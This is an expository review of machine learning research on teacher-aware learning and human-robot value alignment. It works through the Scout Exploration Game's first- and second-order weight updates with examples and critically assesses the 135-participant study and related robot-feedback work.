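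To calculate the average gradient in the labelled tasks, the learner needs the correct label for every example in the batch, including those the teacher didn't choose. Yuan and colleagues consider this a mild requirement for batches of 20, but they also tested a weaker version in which the learner saw only one random unchosen example alongside the chosen one. The teacher-aware learner still outperformed the naive one. It learned faster when it saw more of the unchosen examples, because they better represented the options the teacher had.

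Some kinds of feedback don't include labels for any of the alternatives the teacher could have chosen. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews systems that learn to outline objects in images while a person corrects their mistakes. Someone who marks a few wrong patches leaves the rest of the image unmarked, so the learner generally doesn't know the correct labels for the other places she could have marked.

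The extra term also makes the steps longer, which weakens the comparison with the naive learner. On the map with random rewards, β was 25,000, so the coefficient 2α²β was 0.05, or fifty times the ordinary learning rate. Yuan and colleagues set β so that the model initially gave one example in the batch a probability above 80 per cent. If the teacher chose that example, the bracket shrinks to at most a fifth of the difference between its gradient and the average of the rest, but the extra step could still be around ten times as long as the ordinary one. All the learners used a learning rate of 0.001, so a naive learner with a higher rate might have closed part of the gap. This is less of a concern for Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, where β was 1,000 and the coefficient was only twice the learning rate. The teacher-aware learner still did better there.

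### A teacher who chooses the least helpful example

Yuan and colleagues repeated the experiments with an adversarial teacher, who never gave a false label but always chose the example with the smallest teaching volume. The naive learner barely improved. The teacher-aware learner learned steadily once the researchers made β negative, so that it modeled her as preferring unhelpful examples.

A negative β reverses the extra step, so the learner moves away from the lesson it received and towards the average lesson in the batch. The average is more useful because the teacher deliberately picked the worst lesson. Her choices are informative, as a helpful teacher's are, because she follows a rule that the learner knows. But the learner didn't discover her intentions itself. The researchers set the sign of β, and with a positive β the same update would have pushed the estimate further in the least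 useful direction.

Even with a helpful teacher, the learner's model of her can become less accurate over time. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Yuan and colleagues suspected that differences between the teacher's features and the learner's would cause errors to build up, particularly for ambiguous images. They therefore gradually lowered β, so that the learner would infer less from each of her choices as it became less certain why she made them.

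### Learning from people

Human teachers have no reason to follow the teaching-volume formula, so Yuan and colleagues tested whether the method would still help when people did the teaching. They asked 20 university students to teach the rewards of five maps, each a 5×5 grid coloured to show which squares were good, bad or neutral. In each round the computer drew arrows on ten random squares, and the student selected one to tell the learner to move in that direction from that square. Students were told to pick the most helpful arrow given what the learner currently believed. The screen showed the learner's estimated rewards and its most likely moves, and a short warm-up let students see how it responded to their choices.

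Every student taught both a teacher-aware and a naive learner on each map. The two learners started from the same random estimate, and students taught them in random order. The researchers could therefore use paired tests, which compare each student's results with the two learners and so control for differences in how well people teach.

The teacher-aware learner did better on all five maps. Its estimated rewards were closer to the true ones, its choice of moves was closer to the best one, and it collected more reward (p < 0.00001 in each comparison). As Yuan and colleagues expected, it did worse than with the computer teacher, because they had reused their model of that teacher without adapting it to people. The students who taught it may each have followed a different strategy, or no consistent strategy.

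As a check, the researchers paired the same learner with a teacher who picked arrows at random. The learner's advantage disappeared, and its results varied much more. It treated each random arrow as a deliberate choice and drew unsupported conclusions from the nine arrows the teacher hadn't picked. If longer steps alone explained the learner's earlier advantage, they should have helped with the random teacher too. But random arrows are such poor lessons that this test can't settle the question.

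The human result looks more favourable than Milli and Dragan's, in which a robot that expected teaching did no better than a literal one, even with people who had been asked to teach. Milli and Dragan's robots had to interpret whole paths that people had drawn without seeing what any learner believed. The students in this study could see the learner's current estimate and picked from ten visible options, so their choices were probably closer to what the model assumed. The study therefore supports having the learner expect teaching when people know that they are teaching, can see what the learner has understood and choose from a fixed set of options, but it offers less support for reading intentions into ordinary behaviour.

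With a fixed menu, the learner also knows exactly which alternatives the person passed over. Yuan and colleagues suggest using the method in robot interfaces that offer a set list of instructions. In the scout game, the commander has only two options for each plan, accept or reject, and *Communicative Learning* (Yuan, 2022) extends the approach to that case.

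## The Scout Exploration Game: inferring four weights from accepted and rejected plans

The scouts in the 2022 game by Yuan and colleagues get three yes-or-no answers per round and have about 18 rounds to work out four weights. They learn with a version of the teacher-aware update. They first look for weights that would make the accepted plans good and the rejected ones bad, and then for weights that would make these answers the most helpful ones to give.

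### A round of the game

The Scout Exploration Game takes place on a map of 20 × 20 tiles. Three scouts start from a base in the bottom right corner and must find a safe path to the top left. They learn what a tile holds only when one of them gets close enough. On the way they can save time, investigate suspicious devices wired together in loops, explore more tiles and pick up gold bricks.

Each mission gives these four goals weights that sum to 1, and only the commander sees them. Yuan and colleagues wrote seven missions. Four have one dominant goal, two have a pair of equally important goals, and the last values everything except resources. The scouts start every game with a weight of 0.25 on each goal and may end up with any four weights that sum to 1. They don't use the list of seven missions, which would let them compute an exact posterior with Bayes' rule.

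The commander's screen shows whatever the scouts have uncovered, so Yuan assumes in his dissertation that both sides have the same beliefs about the terrain. This makes the inference much simpler, because the scouts can attribute a rejected route to the commander's weights without considering whether her beliefs about the map differ from theirs.

Gao (2022), in *Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration*, a dissertation by another of the game's designers, sets out the order of events in a round:

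1. The scouts observe the tiles around them and update their map.
2. Each scout proposes a route, in some versions of the game with an explanation.
3. The commander accepts or rejects each of the three routes.
4. The scouts update their shared estimate of her weights.
5. The scouts move. A scout whose route she accepted follows it as far as unexpected obstacles allow, and a scout whose route she rejected plans a new one with the updated weights.

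A scout can't make a second proposal in the same round. If it could keep asking until the person agreed, she would in effect be steering it remotely, and it would have little need to learn what she wants. The scouts skip proposals in rounds where they don't need an answer.

The commander could not plan the routes herself. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the scouts' planning problem has about 10¹²⁶ possible continuations, compared with 10¹²³ for chess. Her own task is much smaller, since accepting or rejecting each of three routes allows eight combinations of answers per round, or about 10¹⁶ possible sequences over 18 rounds.

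### Why the scouts propose their best plan

The scouts have seen only part of the map, so to compare plans they sample several possible versions of it, simulate each plan on every version, and average the results for each of the four goals. These averages are the plan's features, f. The plan's value is θ · f, where θ is the scouts' current estimate of the weights. Yuan and colleagues count (20 × 20)³, or 64 million, joint plans for three scouts, which is too many to evaluate. The scouts therefore use rules of thumb to build a smaller set of candidates and choose the best one.

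The scouts then show the commander this best plan. Bıyık and colleagues' robots instead asked whichever question had the highest information gain. Yuan and colleagues argue that this approach suits a robot questioning an oracle but not one working with a person. The most informative plan tends to be one the scouts are very unsure about, and a commander who keeps seeing doubtful plans may decide that her scouts are unreliable. She would also find it harder to tell what they had learned, because a plan chosen as a test doesn't reflect their priorities the way their best plan does. Seeing the best plan lets her notice what they have got wrong and correct it with her answers.

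The scouts have little choice anyway, because a robot with only a single estimate of θ can't rank questions by information gain.

If the scouts always propose their best plans, a goal can go untested for a long time. For example, if there is no gold in the part of the map they can reach, all their candidate routes score the same on resources, and neither an acceptance nor a rejection gives evidence about that weight. A scout that tracked its uncertainty could detect the gap and look for a route that tested the weight. Yuan and colleagues did not compare best plans with informative ones, so their case rests on their argument about how the commander would react. That argument is plausible, particularly for a game in which her answers depend on what she thinks the scouts have understood.

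### The first-order update

The first-order model assumes that the commander judges each route on its merits and considers the three routes separately. For route i, the scouts compare the joint plans that include it with those that leave it out. Write f(with i) and f(without i) for the features of the two groups, and Δᵢ for the difference between them:

Δᵢ = f(with i) − f(without i)

If Δ is (0.4, −0.2, −0.1, −0.1), then including the route saves time at some expense to devices, surveying and resources. The Boltzmann choice model gives the probability that she accepts:

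P(accept i | θ) = exp(β₁ θ·f(with i)) / [exp(β₁ θ·f(with i)) + exp(β₁ θ·f(without i))]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by the first exponential gives 1 / (1 + exp(−β₁ θ·Δᵢ)), so only the difference matters. The probability of a full set of answers is the product of the probabilities for the three routes.

The published formula defines f(with i) as a sum over all candidate plans that include the route, and f(without i) as a sum over all those that don't. This looks odd because if a route appears in only a few candidates, the second sum could be larger simply because it covers more plans. Averages would make the comparison fair, so the examples below treat Δ as a difference between averages.

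The scouts now take a gradient step. As with any Boltzmann model, the gradient is β₁ times the observed features minus the expected ones. Let pᵢ be the probability of acceptance that the scouts predict from their current weights. The expected features are

pᵢ f(with i) + (1 − pᵢ) f(without i)

If the commander accepts the route, the observed features are f(with i), and subtracting the expected ones leaves (1 − pᵢ)Δᵢ. If she rejects it, the observed features are f(without i), and the subtraction leaves −pᵢΔᵢ. Writing aᵢ for her answer, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, covers both cases:

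g = β₁ Σ (aᵢ − pᵢ) Δᵢ

For each of the three routes, the sum includes the route's feature difference multiplied by the difference between her answer and the prediction. This is the gradient of logistic regression. The scouts multiply g by the learning rate α, add the product to θ, and project the result back to positive weights that sum to 1.

Because the scouts propose what they think is best, they usually expect acceptance, so a rejection changes their estimate more than an acceptance does. If they expect her to accept with probability 90 per cent, an acceptance moves the estimate by 0.1 αβ₁Δ and a rejection moves it by 0.9 αβ₁Δ in the opposite direction. This is reasonable if she answers carefully, but if she clicks reject by mistake, the estimate moves in the wrong direction by nine times as much as a correct acceptance would have improved it.

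### The second-order update

The second-order model assumes that the commander also thinks about what her answers will do to the scouts' estimate. She knows how a first-order scout would update, so for each of the eight combinations of answers she can work out where the estimate would land. She prefers combinations that land close to the true weights, θ*:

q(answers | θ*) ∝ exp(−β₂ |θ + α g(answers) − θ*|²)

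Here g(answers) is the first-order gradient that a given combination would produce, and β₂ measures how reliably she picks the combination that helps most.

This is the choice rule of the teacher-aware learner with one approximation removed. The squared distance after an update equals the squared distance before it minus the teaching volume, and the distance before it is the same for all eight combinations, so it cancels. The earlier teacher had to estimate the teaching volume, but the commander in this model uses the exact value, which requires her to know θ.

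Yuan multiplies the two likelihoods together and takes a gradient step on the logarithm of the product. The second likelihood contributes the same kind of term as before, the observed gradient minus the average one:

new θ = θ + α g(observed) + 2α²β₂ [g(observed) − average g]

The average runs over the eight combinations, each counted according to its probability under q. (One intermediate line of the dissertation's derivation drops the minus signs in the exponents, but the final formula is right.)

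Like the earlier learner, the scouts substitute the result of the first-order step, θ + αg(observed), for the unknown true weights when they calculate q. This makes the distance for the observed answers zero, so the scouts always treat those answers as the most helpful ones she could have given and cannot detect her mistakes.

### One acceptance, step by step

Suppose a single route has Δ = (0.4, −0.2, −0.1, −0.1), in the order time, devices, surveying and resources. The scouts start the game with a weight of 0.25 on each goal, β₁ and β₂ are both 1, and α is 0.5. These values are only for illustration, because the article's main text does not give the ones the real scouts used.

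The differences in Δ add up to zero and the weights are equal, so θ·Δ is zero and the scouts predict acceptance with probability 0.5. The commander accepts, so the gradient is (1 − 0.5)Δ, or (0.2, −0.1, −0.05, −0.05). Adding half of that to the starting weights gives the first-order result, (0.35, 0.20, 0.225, 0.225).

For the second-order term, the scouts work out the update a rejection would have produced. Its gradient is −0.5Δ, so the weights would have moved to (0.15, 0.30, 0.275, 0.275). The scouts use the first-order result as their stand-in for the true weights. The weights after acceptance are at a squared distance of 0 from this stand-in, and the weights after rejection are at 0.055. Since exp(−0.055) is about 0.946, the model gives acceptance a probability of 1/1.946, or 51.4 per cent, and rejection 48.6 per cent.

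The average gradient is 0.514 × 0.5Δ − 0.486 × 0.5Δ, or about 0.014Δ. Subtracting this from the observed gradient of 0.5Δ leaves 0.486Δ. The coefficient 2α²β₂ is 0.5, so the extra step is 0.243Δ, almost as long as the first-order step of 0.25Δ.

| | Time | Devices | Surveying | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After the first-order step | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
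| After the second-order step | 0.447 | 0.151 | 0.201 | 0.201 |

All the weights are still positive and sum to 1, so the projection changes nothing.

One acceptance has nearly doubled the weight on time, which is much more than the evidence justifies. If the scouts had kept a full posterior, starting from a uniform prior over all sets of weights that sum to 1, the same acceptance would have raised the average weight on time from 0.25 to only 0.26. This is because at β₁ = 1 a commander with almost any weights would accept this route about half the time. Long steps do have some advantage in a game of 18 rounds, since scouts that moved by 0.01 at a time would need most of the game to identify even a dominant goal. But long steps also make the estimate depend heavily on the last few answers.

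### What the second-order term changes

The worked example raises a doubt about whether the second-order term does anything that a higher learning rate would not. With one route, it can't change the direction of the step. The gradients for acceptance and rejection, β₁(1 − p)Δ and −β₁pΔ, differ by exactly β₁Δ. The bracket in the second-order term equals that difference multiplied by the probability that q gives to the other answer. When the commander accepts, the complete update is therefore

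α β₁ [(1 − p) + 2αβ₂ q(reject)] Δ

Both parts in the square brackets are positive, so the second-order term only lengthens the step. For a rejection, both parts are negative, so the term again only lengthens the step. In the example, a first-order scout with a learning rate of 0.99 would have reached the same weights.

A single higher learning rate would not, however, match the second-order update in every round. The first-order step shrinks as the scouts become surer that the commander will accept, but the extra step does not. This is because the scouts use one of the two possible landing points as a stand-in for the true weights, and the points are always αβ₁|Δ| apart, so q(reject) depends only on that distance. If the scouts in the example had expected acceptance with probability 90 per cent, the first-order step would have shrunk to 0.05Δ, while the extra step would still have been 0.243Δ.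 The second-order term therefore matters most when the scouts were least surprised by the answer. If the commander kept accepting this route, first-order scouts would bring the weight on devices down to zero at the sixth acceptance and second-order scouts at the third.

With several routes the direction can change. Let qᵢ be the total probability that the model gives to combinations in which she accepts route i. The update before projection is

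α β₁ Σ [(aᵢ − pᵢ) + 2αβ₂ (aᵢ − qᵢ)] Δᵢ

Each route moves the estimate along its own Δᵢ, and the second-order term changes how far. The prediction pᵢ depends on how good the route looks to the scouts, while qᵢ depends on how much her answers would move their estimate. A route can therefore have a small effect in one part of the update and a large effect in the other.

Suppose the scouts already have a weight of 0.60 on time, 0.10 on devices and 0.15 on each of the other two goals. Route A gains 0.3 on time and loses 0.3 on devices. Route B gains 0.3 on surveying and loses 0.3 on resources. With β₁ at 15, the scouts expect her to accept A with probability 90 per cent and B with probability 50 per cent. She accepts both. With α at 0.02 and β₂ at 25, the results are:

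| | Time | Devices | Surveying | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| After the first-order step | 0.609 | 0.091 | 0.195 | 0.105 |
| After the second-order step | 0.645 | 0.055 | 0.231 | 0.069 |

The first-order step comes mostly from route B, since the scouts already expected her to accept A. It moves the weight on surveying about five times as far as the weight on time. In the second-order model, accepting either route would shift the estimate by the same distance, so q gives each a probability of 60 per cent and the extra step counts them equally. In the complete update, the weight on surveying moves less than twice as far as the weight on time, a change in direction that a higher learning rate could not have produced.

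The second-order term never reverses the pull of an individual route, because aᵢ − pᵢ and aᵢ − qᵢ are both positive for an acceptance and both negative for a rejection. It can only change how strongly each route pulls relative to the others. Yuan and colleagues don't report these results about length and direction, which are derived from their equations. The results suggest that a test of the second-order term should compare the full update with a first-order one that has a tuned learning rate, and should use rounds with more than one plan.

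### Rejections meant as lessons

The derivation also bears on the main reason for giving scouts a second-order model. The commander may reject a decent route because she thinks the scouts' weight on devices is still 0.2, when it has reached 0.5. Scouts who understood her reason would discount the rejection. But if she is responding to that route alone, Yuan and colleagues' update moves the scouts further than a literal reading of the rejection would.

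There are two causes. First, the model assumes that the commander knows the scouts' current weights, so it can't represent her outdated guess of 0.2. Second, it multiplies the two likelihoods, so it treats every answer as both a sincere verdict on the route and a lesson. A rejection that she meant purely as a lesson still counts in full as evidence that the route was bad. The product is also not strictly a likelihood, because its values for the eight combinations don't add up to 1.

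The update does capture a different part of teaching. A helpful commander picks the answers whose landing point is closest to the truth, so the scouts can infer from her choice that the truth is probably nearer to that point than to the alternatives. With three routes and eight landing points, this gives them some information about where to look, but not about how far to go. They have to rely on later rounds to correct any overshoot.

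### Where sampling comes in

The article and Yuan's dissertation both describe the weight update as projected gradient ascent, so Metropolis sampling plays no part in learning the weights. The supplement to the article cites the 1953 paper in which Metropolis and colleagues introduced the method, and a 2002 paper by Tu and Zhu that uses a related method to divide images into regions. The sampler most likely generates the candidate routes from which the scouts choose, since their messages describe a proposed route as being "in the top 1% of sampled trajectories" for saving time.

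If so, its proposal distribution suggests changes to a route inside the planner, which the commander never sees, and is unrelated to the plan proposals on her screen. When planning, the scouts also use sampling to account for their uncertainty about the map, averaging a plan's features over possible maps, but they don't account for their uncertainty about her weights.

### Limits of the model

A linear value function means that the tenth gold brick is worth as much as the first. A commander who wanted only a few bricks would accept gold-rich routes early in the game and reject them later, and the scouts would interpret this as a contradiction and move the weight up and down. Yuan and colleagues say that the method extends to nonlinear values if the designer replaces the weighted sum and its gradient. For goals with diminishing returns, redefining the features could be enough, since the value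 could remain linear in the weights. If the value were nonlinear in the weights, the scouts could no longer plan with the average weights alone, because a plan's average value would differ from its value at the average weights.

That argument about averages also doesn't quite fit how the scouts learn. It justifies planning with the mean of their belief about θ, and the article describes their estimate as that mean. But a gradient step on the likelihood doesn't compute a mean, so the estimate is better described as a running best guess. In the worked example, the posterior mean for time was 0.26, while the gradient estimate was 0.35 even before the second-order term.

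The hardest assumption to defend seems to be that the commander knows the first-order update. To choose her answers as the model says, she would need the scouts' four current weights, the learning rate and the feature differences for each route, including those that depend on plans she never sees. Yuan and colleagues stop at this depth of reasoning because they consider it manageable for a person. It is reasonable to think people can follow that many levels, but that doesn't mean they can do the arithmetic. A person could perhaps manage a rough version, such as "rejecting this will make them care more about devices", and with only eight combinations to choose from, she may often pick the same answers as she would with the full calculation.

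The model also assumes the commander expects the scouts to use the first-order rule, but they use the second-order one, so she would mispredict how they update. In the worked example, suppose her true weights are (0.35, 0.20, 0.225, 0.225). She expects her acceptance to move the scouts' estimate exactly there, but it overshoots, to 0.447 for time. After a few rounds she might notice that the scouts overreact and start to hold back, which the model doesn't allow for. Li and colleagues give their simulated person a particle filter for tracking the robot's belief, but the commander has only the proposed routes and whatever the scouts tell her.

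The same formula also describes every commander, with the same β₁ and β₂ whether the player is careful or careless. Yuan and colleagues suggest that scouts could fit these settings to one person by playing several games with her. So far, each game starts over with equal weights. In BIGAI's *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023), an article from the Beijing institute that took part in the research, Yuan points out that people would want one household robot to help with many chores, whereas the scouts learn their commander's values for a single task. The team had tested the system only in simulation and hoped to move on to physical robots.

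## The Scout Exploration Game: what 135 participants showed

The scouts can explain why they propose a route, which can help the commander follow what the scouts have learned. Yuan and colleagues tested how much these explanations help by having three groups of students play the same game with the same scouts, varying only the amount of explanation.

### What each group saw

The participants were students from two University of California campuses, who received course credit and played in a web browser. They first had to pass a quiz on the rules and could retake it once. The researchers randomly assigned each student to a group and to one of the seven missions. The main analysis covers 45 people per group.

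In the plans-only group, the scouts drew their routes on the map and stated in a neutral sentence which scout proposed which route. In the brief-explanation group, they also named the route's main advantage, for example that it was among the best 1 per cent for saving time. In the full-explanation group, they added what the route would sacrifice and how their weights were changing. A scout might explain that it was trying to save more time at the expense of surveying and resources.

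Games averaged about 16 rounds in all three groups, or about 48 verdicts on individual routes. Players with full explanations spent about two minutes on each round, compared with about 80 seconds in the other groups.

After each round, participants rated their satisfaction with the latest proposals and explanations. Every second round, they also set four sliders to show what weights they thought the scouts currently had. The scouts were never given the slider answers, but having to estimate the weights probably made participants think about them more than an ordinary user would. All three groups answered this question, so it can't explain the differences between them, but it may have made everyone a more attentive teacher.

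### How the scouts chose their wording

The route planner supplied the content of each explanation, including what the scouts had observed and their current estimate of the weights. The scouts inserted this content into a sentence template. The templates differed, for example, in whether they mentioned a target or described what would have happened otherwise. Some were shortened versions for messages the commander had already seen. Yuan and colleagues compare this shortening to the way raising an arm before a playful hit gradually becomes a signal for play among chimpanzees.

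The scouts used a hidden Markov model to help choose a template. Such a model treats each observation as noisy evidence about a hidden state that changes from step to step. Here the hidden state was the kind of explanation the commander currently found useful, and the observations were her satisfaction ratings. If she rated long comparisons poorly and short statements well, the model would raise the probability that she preferred short statements, and the scouts would use more of them.

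The scouts therefore adapted to the explanations the commander liked, which were not always the ones she needed. Yuan and colleagues describe the explainer as drawing on both levels of theory of mind, but their formal model gives the scouts beliefs only about the map, the commander's weights and her preferences among explanations. It doesn't include an estimate of what she thinks the scouts' weights are, so the scouts could not choose a remark to correct a mistaken impression. The experiment therefore tested robots that explain themselves without using a second-order model to decide what to say.

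### Measuring agreement with Kendall's τ

Yuan and colleagues measured agreement between two sets of weights with Kendall's τ, which compares how they rank the goals. Four goals form six pairs. For each pair, the two rankings either agree or disagree about which goal matters more, and

τ = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / 6

Suppose the true weights are 0.4 for time, 0.3 for devices, 0.2 for surveying and 0.1 for resources, and the scouts estimate them as 0.35, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.20. The scouts correctly rank time above everything else and surveying above resources, so four pairs agree. They wrongly rank devices below both surveying and resources, so two pairs disagree, and τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average about 0.

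The researchers used τ in two ways. The first compares the scouts' estimated weights with the mission's true weights to measure how well the scouts have learned. The second compares the participant's slider settings with the scouts' estimated weights at that moment. If the scouts wrongly rank resources first and the participant says that they do, she scores well on the second measure.

τ depends only on the order of the weights, not their sizes. An estimate of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22 would score a perfect 1 in the example, though scouts that planned with it would hardly favour one goal over another. Ties can also lower the score. If a mission has one dominant goal and three equal lesser ones, only three of the six pairs have a right order. Scouts that identified the dominant goal but ranked the others arbitrarily would then score 0.5 with the formula above, or 0.71 with a common correction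 for ties. The article's main text does not list the exact mission weights or explain how it handled ties, so a score of 0.5 may be closer to the maximum than it looks.

### How well the scouts learned

In all three groups, the scouts' estimates were closer to the true ranking at the end of the game than at the start, and the improvement was much larger when the scouts had explained their plans. Each t value in the table is the average change divided by its standard error, so a larger value means stronger evidence of improvement.

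| | Plans only | Brief explanations | Full explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouts' agreement with the true weights (τ) | about 0.2 | about 0.4 | about 0.5 |
| Change in scouts' agreement, start to end | t = 2.85, p = 0.007 | t = 10.15, p < 0.001 | t = 11.45, p < 0.001 |
| Change in participants' understanding of the scouts, start to end | t = 0.29, p = 0.776 | t = 3.27, p = 0.002 | t = 2.81, p = 0.007 |

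The groups already differed a quarter of the way through the game (F(2,132) = 19.09, p < 0.001), after about four rounds and a dozen verdicts. The difference remained until the end (F = 11.62, p < 0.001). The brief and full groups did not differ significantly from each other.

Yuan and colleagues say that 25 per cent of the way into the game, the scouts in every group correctly ranked at least 60 per cent of the goals' importance. This matches a τ of 0.2, since 60 per cent of pairs in agreement minus 40 per cent in disagreement is 20 per cent. Guessing would get half the pairs right, so BIGAI overstates the result when it says the scouts had aligned with the user's values that early. By the same conversion, the scouts that gave explanations got 70 to 75 per cent of the pairs right.

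The scouts' scores also levelled off at about the 25 per cent mark, although most of the feedback was still to come. This may be because ties in the missions limited how high τ could go, or because the update rule took long steps. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, and the scouts learned the same way in every group, the explanations very probably caused the improvement. They could only do this by changing which routes people accepted. They may have helped the commander correct what the scouts believed, as the second-order model assumes. But a brief explanation mostly describes the route. Without one, the commander sees a coloured line across half-explored ground and has to work out whether it saves time or leads to gold. Once she knows that the route is excellent for saving time, she can accept it if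 her mission values time and reject it if not. Her answers then become more reliable evidence about her weights, even if she never thinks about what the scouts have understood. On the four missions with one dominant goal, this would reveal that goal quickly.

### How well people understood the scouts

Participants who saw only plans were no better at estimating the scouts' weights at the end of the game than at the start. Both groups that received explanations improved, but their estimates levelled off about halfway through the game with full explanations and three-quarters of the way through with brief ones.

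From the halfway point on, the full-explanation group understood the scouts better than the plans-only group did (t between 4.29 and 5.09, p < 0.001). Its advantage over the brief group was smaller (p = 0.019, 0.030 and 0.031 at the three times tested). The brief group outperformed the plans-only group only at the end (p = 0.026). A strict correction for comparing three pairs of groups would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and only the difference between the full-explanation and plans-only groups would remain significant. It is plausible that the brief group falls between the other two, but the evidence for that is weaker.

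Part of the improvement may also come from how the two measures are linked. If a participant assumes that the scouts have understood her and sets the sliders to her own mission weights, her score for understanding the scouts equals their score for understanding her. The scouts' score averaged about 0.2 in the plans-only group and 0.4 to 0.5 in the others, so she would seem to understand the scouts better in the explanation groups just because the scouts had learned more. This could account for much of the difference between brief explanations and none. It is less likely to explain the advantage of full explanations over brief ones, since the scouts in those two groups learned about equally well.

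Full explanations also came close to stating the answer. An explanation that a scout wants more time at the expense of surveying and resources reveals how the scout ranks two of the six pairs. The result therefore shows that people can read and remember such statements while playing a fairly demanding game, but not that they can infer a robot's priorities from its behaviour. The plans-only group suggests that people find such inference hard.

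### Why better understanding did not clearly help the scouts

If commanders chose their answers as the second-order model assumes, those who knew the scouts' current weights more accurately should have taught them better. The full-explanation group knew more about the scouts than the brief group did, but its scouts did not learn significantly more.

Yuan and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that studying the map and reading messages from three scouts left participants no attention to spare, so they may have absorbed the extra detail without using it to choose their answers. The longer rounds are consistent with this, but they show only that people spent time on the explanations.

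The other suggestion is that the game gave participants no way to use what they knew. With only eight possible sets of answers per round, a commander can often find the best one from a rough idea of the scouts' weights. Suppose her mission gives devices a weight of 0.6 and a scout proposes a route that avoids them. She should probably reject it whether the scouts' weight on devices is 0.2 or 0.4. The exact weight would matter more if she could say how strongly she objected.

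I find the second reason more convincing, because it would apply even to a player with unlimited attention. An experiment could test it by replacing the two buttons with a scale, which would let well-informed commanders use more of their knowledge.

Full explanations may still have helped the scouts a little, which would make the result less puzzling. The scouts' average τ was about 0.5 with full explanations and 0.4 with brief ones. With 45 people per group, a study has roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations and would often miss a smaller one.

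### Trust

Every five rounds, participants said how confident they were in the scouts and how likely they thought the scouts' actions were to cause harm. Yuan and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups. They note that the scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake, so people had little reason to distrust them even without an explanation. They also suggest that trust depends partly on whether a robot seems socially intelligent, and that a short game may not change this impression. Explanations might matter more for trust in a task where the robots sometimes fail.

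### Limits of the experiment

The results show that the complete system can learn something useful from a few dozen verdicts, particularly when it explains its plans. Yuan and colleagues write that the results verify their computational model, but scouts in every group used the same second-order update, so the experiment can't show whether they learned more with it than they would have with a first-order one. Neither Yuan's dissertation nor Gao's reports such a comparison for this game.

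The public data, *Dataset from: In-situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (2022), might allow a partial test. If the records include enough detail about each route, a researcher could run the same answers through a first-order update with a tuned learning rate and see which estimate is closer to the mission weights. But first-order scouts would have proposed different routes, and people would have answered differently, so a proper comparison needs new participants.

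The way the researchers excluded participants also makes the smaller differences less certain. Of the 167 students who passed the quiz, 19 failed attention checks during the game. The researchers removed 13 of the remaining 148 because their alignment scores were outliers, meaning that at some point in the game the scores were more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the scores) above or below the middle half. Of these 13 people, 4 were in the plans-only group, 2 in the brief group and 7 in the full group.

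Excluding people based on their scores can exaggerate the difference between groups. Suppose the middle half of a successful group scores between 0.33 and 0.67. The rule then removes anyone below about −0.17 but can't remove anyone at the top, because τ never exceeds 1. If the middle half of a weaker group scores between 0 and 0.33, the rule removes anyone above about 0.83, including people with perfect scores. The 13 exclusions probably don't explain the large gap in learning between scouts that explained their plans and those that didn't, but they could affect the narrow advantage of full over brief explanations in how well people understood the scouts. The article's main text does not report the same tests for all 148 participants.

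The game also assigned participants their values. Each commander could look up her exact weights, which stayed the same for the whole game. People using a household robot may be unsure how much they care about speed compared with tidiness, or may change their minds when they see the result. Assigning the weights let the researchers check the scouts' estimate against the true values, but it also made the commander's job easier than it would be outside the laboratory.

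Finally, Yuan and colleagues did not test whether better alignment led to better missions, leaving that to future work. The screen displayed a running score for each goal and a total weighted by the mission's values, but the published analysis covers only rankings and trust. Scouts that ranked the goals more accurately would presumably choose better routes. The gain could be small, though, on maps where the same route served several goals, or if the scouts ranked the goals correctly but misjudged the sizes of the weights.

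## A card-sorting learner that corrects its teacher's beliefs about it

Unlike the scouts, Callaghan and colleagues' card-sorting learner chooses some of its remarks to correct its teacher's false beliefs about it. Earlier robots revealed what they had learned in simpler ways, by looking towards an answer or choosing their questions carefully.

### Looking towards the expected answer

In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), a person teaches a learner to sort objects into three bins. When she picks up an object, the learner moves or looks towards the bin where it expects her to put it, and a wrong guess shows her what it still has to learn.

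In an online experiment, 87 people taught virtual learners, first without these guesses and then with them. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects on an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. The guesses improved the final result only for a learner that started out strongly favouring the nearest bin. People saw it making mistakes with the outer objects and gave it more examples of those. The guesses made no difference to the performance of a learner with no initial bias. Another learner, which lacked a feature it needed for the rule, did worse with the guesses, but the guesses helped people realise that it could not learn.

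Next, 17 students taught a real robot that turned its head towards the bin it expected. Only nine of them understood the gaze, while the others thought the robot was nodding or checking where the object had come from. The nine taught the robot better with the gaze than without it (p = 0.01), but the others did not. Everyone taught without the gaze first, so practice may have helped, though it should have helped both groups. The robot could not detect that nearly half of its teachers had misread it.

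### Questions that show what the robot has learned

A robot's questions also affect what people think it knows. Suppose a robot arm has learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. It might ask a person to compare a low path that stacks the dishes with a high path that drops them somewhere else. The robot can learn from the answer, but the person may conclude that it doesn't know where the dishes go.

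Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, give the robot a model of how people draw such conclusions. Let z list the average of each feature in the robot's learned behaviour, along with its standard deviation, which shows how unsure the robot is. The person expects questions that resemble this behaviour:

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−|(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z|²)

Here μ_Q and σ_Q are the mean and standard deviation of the features across the options in question Q. Suppose the robot is certain that the dishes should end up at distance 0 from the stack, and expects a carrying height of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A question with two paths that both stack the dishes, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, matches this belief exactly, so the exponential is 1. If one path instead leaves the dishes at distance 1, the mean and standard deviation of that feature are both 0.5. The squared distance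 is then 0.5, and the exponential falls to 0.61.

The robot picks the question with the highest value of

information gain + λ × (probability that the person gives to the true z)

where λ sets how much it cares about being understood. Information gain shrinks as the robot learns, so its questions gradually turn into demonstrations of what it knows.

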